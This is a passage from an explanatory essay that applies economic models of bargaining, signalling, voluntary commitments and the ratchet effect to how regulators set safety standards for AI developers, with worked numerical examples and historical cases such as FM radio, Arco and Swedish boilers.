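The regulator may also have evidence, such as classified test results that could change Cedar's mind, but sharing it may not help the regulator. Suppose a developer thinks its own ideal point is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.45. With the squared loss, it accepts any standard up to 0.65, which is twice the average of the two. If the tests revealed the ideal point, the regulator could get a standard of either 0.4 or 0.9, which also average 0.65. Kim and colleagues prove that, with this loss, a proposer never gains from informing the other side if the other side's ideal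 point is certain to be above the status quo. The proposer can gain if the ideal point might be below the status quo, as with a developer that may want no rule at all.

### Hidden knowledge about the technology

Developers also know more than the regulator about what their technology will do. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) presents a model in which a regulator with more companies to ask is less well informed. The paper offers AI as one of its examples.

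In the model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. If the regulator allows the technology, the incumbent and its rivals each make a new product of random quality. The best product wins the whole market, and its maker earns a profit equal to the product's quality. The regulator also wants high quality and doesn't care who wins, but it suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to do harm. The firms know in advance how good every product will be, while the regulator knows only the odds. Before the regulator decides, each firm can recommend a decision or stay silent.

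If the incumbent is the only firm, it recommends the technology exactly when its new product would be better than the old one. The regulator wants the same thing, so it can follow the advice.

When the incumbent has rivals, it recommends the technology only if the new product would be better and the incumbent would sell it. It does not mention improvements that would put it out of business. A rival earns nothing from the existing market, so it recommends the technology whenever it would win, even with a harmful product. The regulator can learn from a rival's advice who would win, but not whether the product is good. So only the incumbent can persuade a regulator that would otherwise ban the technology.

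Suppose each firm has an even chance of making something better than the existing product, and the regulator is very afraid of harm. More competition then makes the technology better but the regulator less likely to allow it. With one firm, the technology is an improvement 50% of the time, and the regulator allows it 50% of the time. With five firms, the best new product is an improvement 97% of the time, but the incumbent recommends the technology only 19% of the time. With ten firms, the figures are 99.9% and 10%.

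A regulator that is less afraid of harm will start to allow the technology by default once there are enough firms, because the best of many products is probably good. Its mistake is then to allow harmful products instead of banning good ones. It bans the technology only if no firm recommends it, because the regulator then knows that the incumbent would win with a product worse than the existing one. As the number of rivals grows, it becomes rarer for no firm to recommend the technology, so the regulator gets fewer warnings about harmful products.

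Callander and Li's historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM and with television. Nobody could test this claim at the time. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed it by well over a decade, and RCA profited from FM when it arrived.

In the model, a regulator that would ban the technology by default does best by giving the incumbent a monopoly, because the incumbent then gives it honest advice. To an outsider, this would look like corruption. A milder remedy is to protect the incumbent for a limited time, so that it can profit from the technology before rivals enter. If the incumbent values each year's profit at 90% of the year before, ten years of protection would persuade it to recommend a technology that will eventually ruin it, provided its own new product is at least 54%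 better than the old one. The regulator would be granting market power in exchange for information, which is a serious drawback in an industry with so few leading companies.

One of two important assumptions here is that a firm with nothing to gain stays silent. With three or more firms, there is also an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any firm that contradicts the rest. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it relies on firms lobbying when they have nothing at stake. But AI companies employ people who speak publicly about risks for reasons other than profit, so some honest advice from parties with nothing to gain is plausible.

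The other assumption is that firms can't prove their claims to the regulator. Callander and Li exclude technologies that a regulator can try out on a small scale or judge from hard evidence. The argument therefore barely applies to whether a model can write working malware, because a regulator can test that. It applies better to the effects of millions of people using a model for a year. On such questions, a regulator should be wary when a leading company warns about a technology that would mainly help its rivals, and should take the company more seriously when it recommends something that would lose it customers.

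### When the developer chooses what to propose

A company that knows which rules are workable can also draft one itself, as several have done with their plans for federal legislation. The regulator then has to ask why the company chose this plan over others it could have proposed.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap*, by Ali and colleagues, shows how suspicion of a company's proposals can block policies that would benefit both sides. In its example, each workable policy has a random value to the company, averaging 1, and its value to the other side is 2 minus that number. About 86% of policies are good for both sides. If the other side can never judge a policy for itself, the company always proposes its own favourite. With three policies, the favourite is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, to the company on average. The other side accepts because it still gains about 0.17 on average. With a fourth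 policy, the company's average rises to 2.08, so the other side would lose on average and should refuse everything.

The earlier figures, in which 84% of proposals are good for both sides but only 34% succeed, come from a version with eight policies and a regulator that can judge the proposal a quarter of the time. When it can't judge, the regulator accepts about 17% of proposals in equilibrium. If it always accepted them, the company would propose too many policies that were good only for itself. If it always refused them, only policies it had judged and approved could pass, so the company would propose good ones, and refusing those would be a mistake.

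Both sides would do better if someone drew one of the eight policies at random. The company's average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the regulator's from 0.10 to 1.03. The company does worse when it can choose what to propose because that freedom makes its proposals suspect.

A more practical remedy is to make the regulator better at judging proposals. Up to a point, this also helps the company. More of its proposals pass, even though they are no better, because the regulator accepts good ones it can now recognise and becomes more willing to accept those it still can't judge. A developer with a sound plan therefore has a selfish reason to want a safety agency with good technical staff. Once the regulator trusts the proposals it can't judge, however, further expertise only hurts the company, because the regulator rejects bad proposals it would otherwise have accepted.

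Requiring the company to put forward two options is less reliable. It helps if only a few policies are workable, because the company's second choice is usually less one-sided than its first. With eight policies and the same regulator, the share of proposals that succeed falls from about a third to about a quarter.

The analysis assumes that a typical workable policy would be good for the regulator. If most rules a company could draft would weaken safety, the regulator is right to refuse what it can't judge, and there is no trap. The model also has only one proposer. A regulator with plans from several companies can ask each company what is wrong with the others' plans, and even a biased rival may point out a flaw that the regulator can check.

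## Voluntary safety measures as signals and as substitutes for law

A moderate developer in the running example does better if the regulator thinks it is extreme, because the regulator then proposes 0.4 instead of 0.9. Companies still publish demanding safety policies and hold back models, even though doing so suggests that they could accept a strict rule.

Economists have studied the same problem among polluting companies. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell explains that a company that can cut pollution cheaply makes a law less likely by cutting a lot voluntarily, but risks revealing that its costs are low and becoming a target for strict enforcement. If it cuts only a little, it blends in with the rest of the industry and can still hope for flexible treatment if a law passes.

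A company may take that risk because it wants the stricter law, which would hurt its rivals more than itself. Or it may expect its voluntary measures to prevent or weaken the law. Most of the research on both explanations concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an inference unless a source makes the link.

### Doing more than the law asks in order to get a stricter law

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, imagines two companies that make the same product. Each can use a clean method or a cheaper one that harms outsiders. One company, the leader, is better at the clean method than its rival. Both companies know whether the clean method is fairly cheap or expensive, but the government doesn't. The government wants what is best for society, so it would require the clean method only if that method were fairly cheap. At first, the government thinks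 the method is probably too expensive to require.

In the first of two periods, there is no law, and the leader decides whether to use the clean method voluntarily. The government sees the leader's choice and decides whether to require the clean method from both companies in the second period. The rival never volunteers, because it has nothing to gain from a law.

The figures below are invented but follow Denicolò's formulas. They show profits in millions of dollars a year.

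| | Clean method is cheap | Clean method is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit if neither company uses it | 111 | 111 |
| Leader's profit if only the leader uses it | 90 | 63 |
| Leader's profit if the law requires it of both | 160 | 141 |
| Rival's profit if the law requires it of both | 23 | 16 |

The law raises the leader's costs, but raises the rival's costs more. The rival cuts output, the price goes up, and the leader earns more than it did without a law. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs."

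The leader would gain from the law even if the clean method were expensive, so the government has no reason to believe the leader's claim that the method is cheap. Using the method is more convincing, because doing so costs the leader $21 million a year if the method is cheap and $49 million if it is expensive.

Volunteering is worthwhile for the leader only if the law would last long enough for it to recover the profit it sacrifices. Suppose the government takes two years to decide, and the leader cares equally about every year's profit. The leader then recovers its sacrifice after the law has lasted about ten months if the method is cheap, or about 3.3 years if it is expensive. So if the law would last two years, a purely selfish leader volunteers only when the method is cheap, and the government regulates exactly when it should. This outcome is called a separating equilibrium.

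If the law would last longer than 3.3 years, the leader has an incentive to volunteer even when the method is expensive. Most laws last longer than that, so imitation is probably the more realistic case, unless the company cares much less about later profits. The government can't respond to every volunteer with a law, because every leader would then volunteer and the government would learn nothing from it.

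Suppose the law would last four years, and the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the method is cheap but needs to be 57% sure before it regulates. In the equilibrium that Denicolò finds more reasonable, the leader always volunteers when the method is cheap and volunteers 32% of the time when it is expensive. When the leader volunteers, the government regulates 82% of the time. In about 19% of all cases, society gets a law that costs more than it is worth. In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers and the government never regulates, even when it should.

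For the same reason, a company might sincerely want a law stricter than its own conduct. Suppose a rule of strictness x that binds everyone is worth 0.45x − x²/2 to the moderate developer. If the developer adopts that strictness alone, it also loses 0.3x in business to less careful rivals, leaving 0.15x − x²/2. It would therefore prefer a law with strictness 0.45, but without a law it would hold itself to only 0.15. A regulator that judged this developer by its conduct would think it more reluctant than the extreme developer.

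Denicolò gives two real cases. In 1992, California's air regulator introduced cleaner-gasoline rules that would make refining considerably more expensive. The industry association opposed them, but Arco, the largest company, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the standard on it. The industry became more concentrated afterwards. Similarly, DuPont broke with other makers of ozone-destroying chemicals in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power when the limits came.

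These cases fit the theory, but Denicolò chose them as illustrations and says that the conditions for this kind of signalling are restrictive. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), which draws on a wider study of health and safety standards, argues that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products and can get them through the scientific information they choose to give regulators.

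An AI company with a large testing team could be in Arco's position. If it tests every model thoroughly before release and still makes money, the government has reason to think mandatory testing is affordable, but it should also ask whether other companies could afford it. In another of Denicolò's examples, the leader has the market to itself, and the law keeps a new competitor out by making entry unprofitable. Critics often suspect large AI companies of wanting regulation for this reason. Exempting smaller developers, as California does for its heavier duties, weakens that motive.

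### Doing enough to avoid a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that people must follow an issue, organise and lobby to get a law passed. They will do so only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do. Suppose a law would set strictness at 0.4, and the public would accept a standard 0.15 weaker to avoid the burden of campaigning. A voluntary standard of 0.25 is then enough to prevent the campaign. Companies thus keep the public out of politics by making it better off, whereas they usually keep competitors out of a market by making entry less rewarding.

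Maxwell and his co-authors found, using data on toxic chemicals, that companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. This supports the claim that companies respond to the threat of a law, but not the claim that their response prevents one. Conservationists might also have pressured companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

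Voluntary measures can also weaken a law that does get proposed. Suppose that developers credibly promise strictness s whether or not the law passes, where s is below v. The promise then becomes the reversion point, just as an existing law would, so a developer accepts only

x ≤ 2v − s

With v = 0.45 and s = 0.3, the strictest law the moderate developer accepts falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Unlike with an existing law, the developers have chosen the reversion point themselves. The 2023 White House commitments were similarly meant to fill the gap before a law. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

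The moderate developer would do even better by promising exactly 0.45. It would then refuse anything stricter and keep the standard it likes best. This offers one answer to the opening puzzle. The promise reveals that the developer is moderate, but the regulator can't exploit the information, because it can no longer threaten the developer with having no rule. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) reaches a similar result for a company that faces a legislature. The company regulates itself up to the edge of the gridlock interval, the range of policies that legislators can't agree to change. Whoever controls the legislature's agenda then has no power over the company. Activists can sometimes push the company further by threatening a campaign against it.

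Society still gains if no law would have passed. Let L be the chance that the regulator ever gets to propose one. Without a promise, average strictness is 0.9L. With a promise of 0.3, it is

0.3(1 − L) + 0.6L = 0.3 + 0.3L

This is higher whenever L is below 0.5, and the cut-off is the same for any promise below 0.45. A regulator with the squared loss fears ending up with nothing, so it prefers the promise whenever L is below about 0.77.

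But these cut-offs assume that the promise doesn't make a proposal less likely. If the promise removes any chance of a law, average strictness is 0.3, and society gains only if L was below one third. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper on activism and company self-regulation, also finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

Experiments suggest that voluntary promises make a law less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials whether they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary measures by companies and asked again. The measures varied in strength, such as making containers from 30% or 70% recycled material, and in whether half or all of the companies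 in the industry took part. Even fairly modest measures reduced support for the law in all three groups.

In simulations based on these results, Malhotra (2019) finds that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when every company took shallow measures, and in 4% when every company took deep ones. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. As a rough illustration, if an industry-wide promise of 0.3 reduced L from 0.68 to 0.16, average strictness would fall from 0.61 to 0.35. People's opinions about packaging may be a poor guide to their opinions about AI, and answering a survey is very different from voting in a legislature.

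The bargaining also depends on whether every developer makes the promise. A company that makes it alone loses business to its rivals, so a law that binds them too becomes more attractive. With the earlier numbers, a lone promise of 0.3 is worth 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.3²/2 = 0 to the moderate developer. This is the same as having no rule, so the developer still accepts a law of up to 0.9. If competition intensifies and the lost business doubles to 0.6x, keeping the promise is worth −0.09, and the developer would accept even the full-strength law, which is worth −0.05. A developer that can't get out of a lone promise may therefore come to support strict law, whereas an industry-wide promise makes developers harder to regulate.

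However, an industry-wide promise is hard to organise. Lyon and Maxwell (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility*, point out that preventing a law is a public good for the industry, since every company benefits whether or not it helped. Each company would therefore like to leave the work to the others. The least careful company has the most to gain from doing so, and its models may be the ones that most need a rule.

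A regulator may need to tell whether a company is adopting safety measures voluntarily to bring about a stricter law or to avoid one. In Denicolò's theory, a stricter law follows and the company welcomes it, perhaps even lobbies for it. In the pre-emption theory, the company would most like no stricter law at all. The fact that a law followed the voluntary measures is weak evidence by itself, because a company may try to prevent a law and fail, or succeed only in weakening it. Rivals' reactions may be more informative, because rivals should resent a company that is trying to raise their costs but be grateful to one that is helping them avoid a stricter law.

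### What makes a promise credible

A promise moves the reversion point only if the developer would keep it after the law had failed. In the example with lost business of 0.3x, the moderate developer would gain about 0.01 by dropping a lone promise of 0.3 and returning to 0.15. If the lost business doubles, it would gain 0.09, eight times as much. A penalty for breaking the promise that looked sufficient when the company made it may therefore be far too small once a rival pulls ahead.

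Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can sink costs by spending something up front, for instance on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

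An AI developer that spends money on a test laboratory may show that it cares about safety or can afford it. But this is a sunk cost, gone whatever the developer does next, so it doesn't stop the developer from ignoring the test results. The developer can prevent that by tying its hands with a promise, if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. A developer that wants to pre-empt a law needs to tie its hands in this way, whereas the leader in Denicolò's model needs only a sunk cost, the profit it gives up before the government decides.

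*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of signal by treating when the sender incurs the cost separately from whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI, and the last column gives some of its examples.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
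|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large test facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it backs down | Publicly committing to test models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Verifying AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover them by following through | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

In Quek's experiments, signals of the first three kinds were more convincing than costless ones only when their costs were high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal in international politics, not whether the sender kept its word.

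A public commitment to test models also constrains a company only weakly, because it depends on outsiders noticing a breach and on someone being willing to punish the company for it. A contract that lets customers leave without penalty, or gives an outside auditor the right to publish its findings, would constrain the company more.

Withholding a model is more obviously costly. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on its Mythos model but gave only selected technology partners access to the model. The lost sales were a sunk cost. Outsiders can learn something about the company from them if a less careful developer would have sold the model, but they don't commit the company to withholding the next one. The signal also becomes less informative as others copy it. TIME's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) reports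 that leading companies are increasingly restricting access to their most capable models.

The Trump administration began planning its own checks on new models a month later. The signalling theory predicts this sequence of voluntary restraint followed by a move towards regulation. But officials may have reacted to what Mythos could do, and might have done the same if Anthropic had released it.

### Pledges that carry penalties

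*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast in the main example. If an unsafe developer wins, it has some chance of losing everything in a disaster.

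With a 50% chance of disaster, their formulas give two safe developers an average payoff of 51 each per step, and two unsafe ones 38.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets about 76 and the safe one gets 0.6. Both earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. This conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between a third and about 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without outside pressure, and below it they are better off taking the risk.

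A regulator that doesn't know the level of risk could punish all unsafe work, but that would also suppress risk-taking that Han and colleagues consider beneficial. They propose letting developers choose whether to pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and if either one then works unsafely, it is punished by losing speed. Developers that refuse to pledge may take risks without punishment.

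Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk is low, most developers work unsafely and refuse to pledge. When the risk is moderate, the most common strategy is to pledge, work safely with a partner that also pledges, and punish a partner that cheats. When the risk is high, most developers work safely without a pledge. The results are similar whether the cheated developer or an outside institution does the punishing.

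The pledge works at moderate risk partly because refusing it brings no advantage. A developer that refuses can't exploit a safe rival, because without an agreement, a rival that was willing to pledge will also work unsafely. Each then gets a payoff of 38.5 instead of 51. Cheating brings no advantage either if punishment is efficient. In one of the main cases, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. If punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

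If nobody punishes cheating, a developer that pledges and then cuts corners gets a payoff of 76 in the model while its honest rival gets 0.6, so the pledge mainly helps dishonest developers find honest ones to exploit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI companies' actual commitments as unilaterally revised and eroded by competition, because a company that weakens its standards gives the others a reason to follow. In the model, a developer can't change its pledge during the race, and its partner always notices if it breaks one.

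Han and colleagues also count only the developers' own gains and losses. By that measure, two developers facing a 30% chance of disaster should both work unsafely, since each gets about 54 instead of 51. If the disaster would also kill people outside the race, almost nobody except the developers would call a rule against unsafe work over-regulation. The freedom to refuse a pledge is therefore much harder to defend for catastrophic risks than for risks that fall mainly on the company and its investors.

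A law can add the penalty that voluntary commitments lack, as California's SB 53 does by making a large developer's own safety framework enforceable. But the developer can still weaken that framework, and is most tempted to do so when a rival is ahead.

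## Revising the standard after developers have responded

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislators tried again with a milder bill. Most regulators can propose a new rule after a refusal, and many can tighten a rule once they see how easily companies comply with it. The earlier calculations for single standards and menus assumed that the regulator does neither. But developers can foresee both, so a company may refuse a rule it could accept in order to get a softer one, or hide how easily it complies to avoid a stricter one.

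### Holding out for a softer offer

Suppose the regulator offers the strict standard of 0.9 and plans to fall back to 0.4 if the developer refuses. If moderate developers always accepted 0.9, the regulator could conclude from a refusal that the developer was extreme. But a moderate developer gains nothing from 0.9 and a lot from 0.4, so it also refuses and waits for 0.4.

The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972. A monopolist that sells a durable good would like to charge a high price first and a lower one later, but patient customers wait for the lower price, which limits what the monopolist can charge at first.

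*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) examines how far this applies when two sides bargain over a policy. In the model, the proposer makes one offer per period until the veto player accepts, and it can't commit to any later offer. An agreement next period is worth only δ times as much as the same agreement now, and δ is close to 1 for patient players. The paper doesn't discuss AI, so treating the proposer as a regulator and the veto player as a developer is an inference.

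Falling offers do not always cost the regulator everything. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, works out a two-type case that covers the running example, because the fall-back of 0.4 is a little weaker than the moderate developer would like. Compared with having no rule, a standard x is worth 0.9x − x² to that developer, so a standard of 0.4 is worth 0.2. If it expects 0.4 next period, it accepts x now when

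0.9x − x² ≥ 0.2δ

With δ = 0.9, it accepts anything up to 0.6. As δ approaches 1, the limit falls to 0.5. A patient regulator therefore gets 0.5 from the moderate developer and 0.4 from the extreme one, the same as with the menu of 0.4 and 0.5, without having to promise anything.

Being able to revise the standard helps the regulator, compared with making a single final offer, if the probability p that the developer is moderate is below 0.5, and hurts it if p is higher. At p = 0.8, the regulator would get an average strictness of 0.72 if it could make one final offer, but only 0.48 if everyone expects it to offer a softer standard later.

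Ali and colleagues find a similar pattern when ideal points can lie anywhere in a range. In what they call a skimming equilibrium, the proposer starts high and lowers its offer quickly in small steps, and the most willing types accept first. A patient developer waits until the offer is close to its ideal point. If some developers want almost no rule, the result is nearly the same as full delegation, in which each developer chooses its favourite standard. They can construct this equilibrium if some types want no rule at all or if no type has an ideal point above 0.5.

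If ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this doesn't harm the regulator, because full delegation was already its best menu. But suppose ideal points become steadily more common across that range, until they are three times as common at 0.5 as at 0. For a regulator that values each increase in strictness equally, the best single offer is then about 0.55. About 58% of developers accept it, so the average strictness across all developers is 0.32. If the regulator can't stop itself from making further offers, that average falls to 0.29.

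### Settling with reluctant developers first

Ali and colleagues' main result is that a proposer can avoid this loss by starting with a lenient offer that only reluctant types accept. If a developer refuses it, the proposer knows the developer is fairly willing to accept regulation and has no reason to soften the next offer. They call this leapfrogging. It can work because a developer that wants some regulation may turn down a rule it considers too weak. A seller couldn't do the same, because every buyer would accept the low price.

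Suppose a reluctant company has an ideal point of 0.4, a willing one has an ideal point of 0.6, and each company's loss is proportional to its distance from its ideal point. Both would accept 0.8. The regulator instead offers slightly less than 0.2, then 1 if the company refuses. The reluctant company takes the first offer because it would never accept 1. The willing company is slightly closer to 1 than to the first offer, so it is prepared to wait. If there is an 80% chance that the company is willing, average strictness is about 0.84, compared with 0.8 if both types get the same rule.

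This order of offers is an equilibrium if the probability that a company is willing is between about 0.75 and 0.86. Below that range, the regulator does better by setting 0.8 for everyone. Above it, the regulator tries the full-strength rule first and only sometimes makes the lenient offer after a refusal.

No promise is necessary here because 1 is the rule the regulator wants most. By the second round, the regulator knows that the company would accept even 1.2, but it does not want to ask for that.

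The running example lacks this safeguard. At p = 0.7, the best menu for a regulator with the squared loss was 0.23 and 0.67. The regulator cannot reproduce it by offering 0.23 first and then 0.67. Only a moderate developer would refuse 0.23, so after a refusal the regulator would offer 0.9, the standard it wants from a moderate developer, instead of 0.67. That developer gains about 0.15 from a standard of 0.23 and nothing from 0.9, so it foresees the second offer and accepts 0.23. The regulator then gets 0.23 from everyone, which is worse for it than the pooled standard of 0.4.

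Ali and colleagues note that leapfrogging never works with two rounds if the more willing type's ideal point is below 0.5, as it is here. With more rounds, it can work for some values of p.

In the more general model, the regulator's remaining uncertainty restores its credibility. Suppose higher ideal points are more common. The regulator first offers 0, which amounts to an offer to drop the matter for good. The 42% of developers with ideal points below about 0.27 accept. After a refusal, the regulator knows only that the ideal point is between about 0.27 and 0.5. Every developer in that group would accept 0.55, so the regulator has no reason to offer less. It also can't identify the moderate developers, so it doesn't demand 0.9 from them. Average strictness returns to 0.32, the same as if the regulator could commit to a single offer.

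The first offer has to be worthless to developers. A developer at 0.27 gains nothing from the next offer, 0.55, so it would accept any first offer worth having, as would developers slightly above it. The regulator can therefore reproduce a minimum standard with a right to refuse, but not a menu with a useful lenient route.

This outcome requires both sides to be patient and a developer's loss to grow with the square of the distance between the standard and its ideal point. The regulator's best menu must be a minimum standard with free choice above it. The explicit construction also needs the same limits on ideal points as the skimming equilibrium. Developers must expect the regulator to hold firm. If it opens with any offer other than 0, they expect a slide towards softer rules and wait for it. The same regulator and developers could end up in either equilibrium, and Ali and colleagues attribute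 the difference to "norms" about how such bargaining goes.

California and New York both passed softer laws than they first proposed, which might teach developers to expect concessions. The FRONTIER Act was stricter than the draft before it, but it is a poor example of leapfrogging because the main objection to the earlier draft was that it took too much power from the states.

### When good performance brings a stricter rule

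Bargaining in this model ends once the developer accepts a standard. In practice, the regulator keeps watching how the developer copes. Suppose a standard of 0.4 is in force and an agency can tighten it without the developer's consent. The moderate developer would gain 0.0025 a year by going slightly further, to 0.45. But if the agency then recognises it as moderate and raises the standard to 0.9, the developer would lose 0.2 a year compared with staying at 0.4, so it does only the minimum.

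In what economists call the ratchet effect, people hide how well they could perform because they expect good performance to bring tougher demands. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) gives the example of a worker who hides their ability because the manager would respond with more work or lower pay.

*The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) applies the idea to pollution. In the model, a regulator sets the minimum amount by which a firm must cut its emissions, without knowing what the cuts cost. The firm also pays a tax on each unit it emits, so it may cut more than the standard requires. If it does, the regulator can work out the firm's costs from the size of the cut and set the ideal standard next time.

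An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might not want to reveal that its costs are low. Cutting q tonnes costs the firm q²/2 dollars and saves it $50 a tonne in tax. It gains most by cutting 50 tonnes, which leaves it $1,250 better off than cutting nothing. Cutting only the 40 tonnes that the standard requires would leave it $1,200 better off. If the firm cuts 50, the regulator sees that its costs are low and requires 100 tonnes from the next year on, which leaves it with no gain. If it cuts 40, the regulator still thinks its costs may be high and requires 60, which leaves it $1,200 better off. Hiding its costs therefore loses the firm $50 in the first year and gains it $1,200 in every later year.

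Ambec and Coria find that firms with the lowest costs may still reveal that their costs are low, because the tax makes large cuts so profitable, but fewer do so than if firms ignored the future. The regulator therefore sets a more lenient first standard than it would if it never planned to revise it. A lenient standard gives more firms a reason to exceed it, and the regulator learns from those that do. It then tightens the standard for everyone, including the firms that did the minimum.

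### What happened to Swedish boilers

Ambec and Coria compare this theory with Sweden's rules on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain. Since the 1980s, county authorities have set a separate emission standard for each boiler and revised it from time to time. In 1992 the national government added a tax of 40 kronor per kilogram emitted, but only on boilers that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of energy a year. It lowered the threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996 and 25 in 1997. The study covers the standards of 739 boilers between 1980 and 2012.

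| | Untaxed boilers | Taxed boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boilers | 223 | 516 |
| Share of standards revised | 41% | 60% |
| Average tightening (milligrams per megajoule) | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Average years between revisions | 6.7 | 6.0 |

An earlier draft, Ambec and Coria (2020), reports that after 1992 the average standard became 48% stricter for taxed boilers and 31% stricter for untaxed ones.

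After the researchers allowed for a boiler's size, industry and county, the year, and the time since its last revision, authorities were still more likely to revise the standards of taxed boilers. The first revision was about 14 milligrams per megajoule, or about 40%, stricter for taxed boilers than for untaxed ones. But the tax had no clear effect on how much authorities tightened standards across all revisions, or among boilers that were already running in 1992. The researchers suggest that authorities may have applied what they learned from taxed boilers to untaxed ones.

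Among taxed boilers, authorities were more likely to revise the standards of those that had beaten their standard by more than the median margin. These revisions were not clearly stricter, except for boilers already running when the tax began, where the extra tightening was about 24%. Authorities also revised standards more often for boilers with emission-reducing equipment. For boilers that predated the tax, these revisions seem to have been milder, perhaps because authorities wanted to reward the investment, but the evidence that they were milder is statistically weak.

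This is fair evidence that regulators respond to good performance by revisiting the rule. It doesn't show that firms hid their performance, because showing that would require knowing what they could have achieved. Only taxed boilers had to measure and report their emissions, so authorities may have revised the standards for them more often simply because they had the data.

### AI rules that follow industry practice

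The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice will often require signatories to "adopt at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company that invents a better test for dangerous capabilities may therefore raise the standard it has to meet. It can avoid this by keeping the test to itself or never developing it. But if the test is cheap for the company and expensive for its rivals, the company has an incentive to raise the standard, as Arco had with cleaner gasoline.

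Detailed rules that don't change also give developers no reason to improve on the practices they codify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point when comparing such rules with safety cases, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) makes a similar argument for broad principles, partly because companies developed many of today's safety practices themselves.

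The ratchet effect weakens both arguments. A broad principle encourages a company to improve only if the regulator doesn't turn each improvement into next year's minimum. An official who has read one excellent safety case may expect every later one to be as good.

The ratchet effect gives a company a reason to hide good news, such as that a safeguard cost very little, or that a test it described as taking three months took two weeks. The company already has obvious reasons to hide an accident, whether or not the rules ever change.

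### Schedules, reviews and promises

A regulator could remove this incentive by fixing future standards in advance, for example at 0.4 now and 0.5 in two years, whatever companies do in the meantime. The moderate developer could then move to 0.45 immediately without affecting its future obligations. However, the regulator couldn't use what it learns to revise the standards, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI.

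In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a closely related choice, whether a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology should change over time on a fixed schedule or in response to new evidence. Scaling up produces evidence about the technology's effects but may make a dangerous mistake irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. A fixed schedule uses none of this evidence.

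Legislators can also change a schedule. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, it is now due to take full effect in 2028. A company that expects such changes may still hide its performance, or lobby for a delay instead.

A review clause fixes the rule until a set date, when the regulator can reconsider it. A statement published with the EU Code and reproduced in *AI Act Documents* recommended reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. But predictability does little to stop the ratchet. In the running example, a moderate developer that goes to 0.45 before the review gains 0.0025 a year until then and loses 0.2 a year afterwards. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, the review would have to be about 42 years away for openness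 to leave it better off.

Limiting how much the regulator can tighten the standard works much better. The moderate developer is equally happy with 0.4 and 0.5. If the law said that no review could raise the standard above 0.5, this developer could do its best straight away and lose nothing later. Ambec and Coria similarly argue that a pollution regulator would persuade more low-cost firms to reveal their costs if it could commit to asking less than the ideal amount from those that do.

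The regulator could also promise not to use a company's compliance data against it. In US aviation, for example, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. That protects pilots from penalties, but an AI company that reveals it can comply cheaply needs protection from a stricter rule. The regulator could provide this by basing each company's standard on the performance of the others, which economists call yardstick competition. A company then can't raise its own standard by doing well. With so few frontier developers, though, the others may not be comparable, and the companies could agree to do the minimum.

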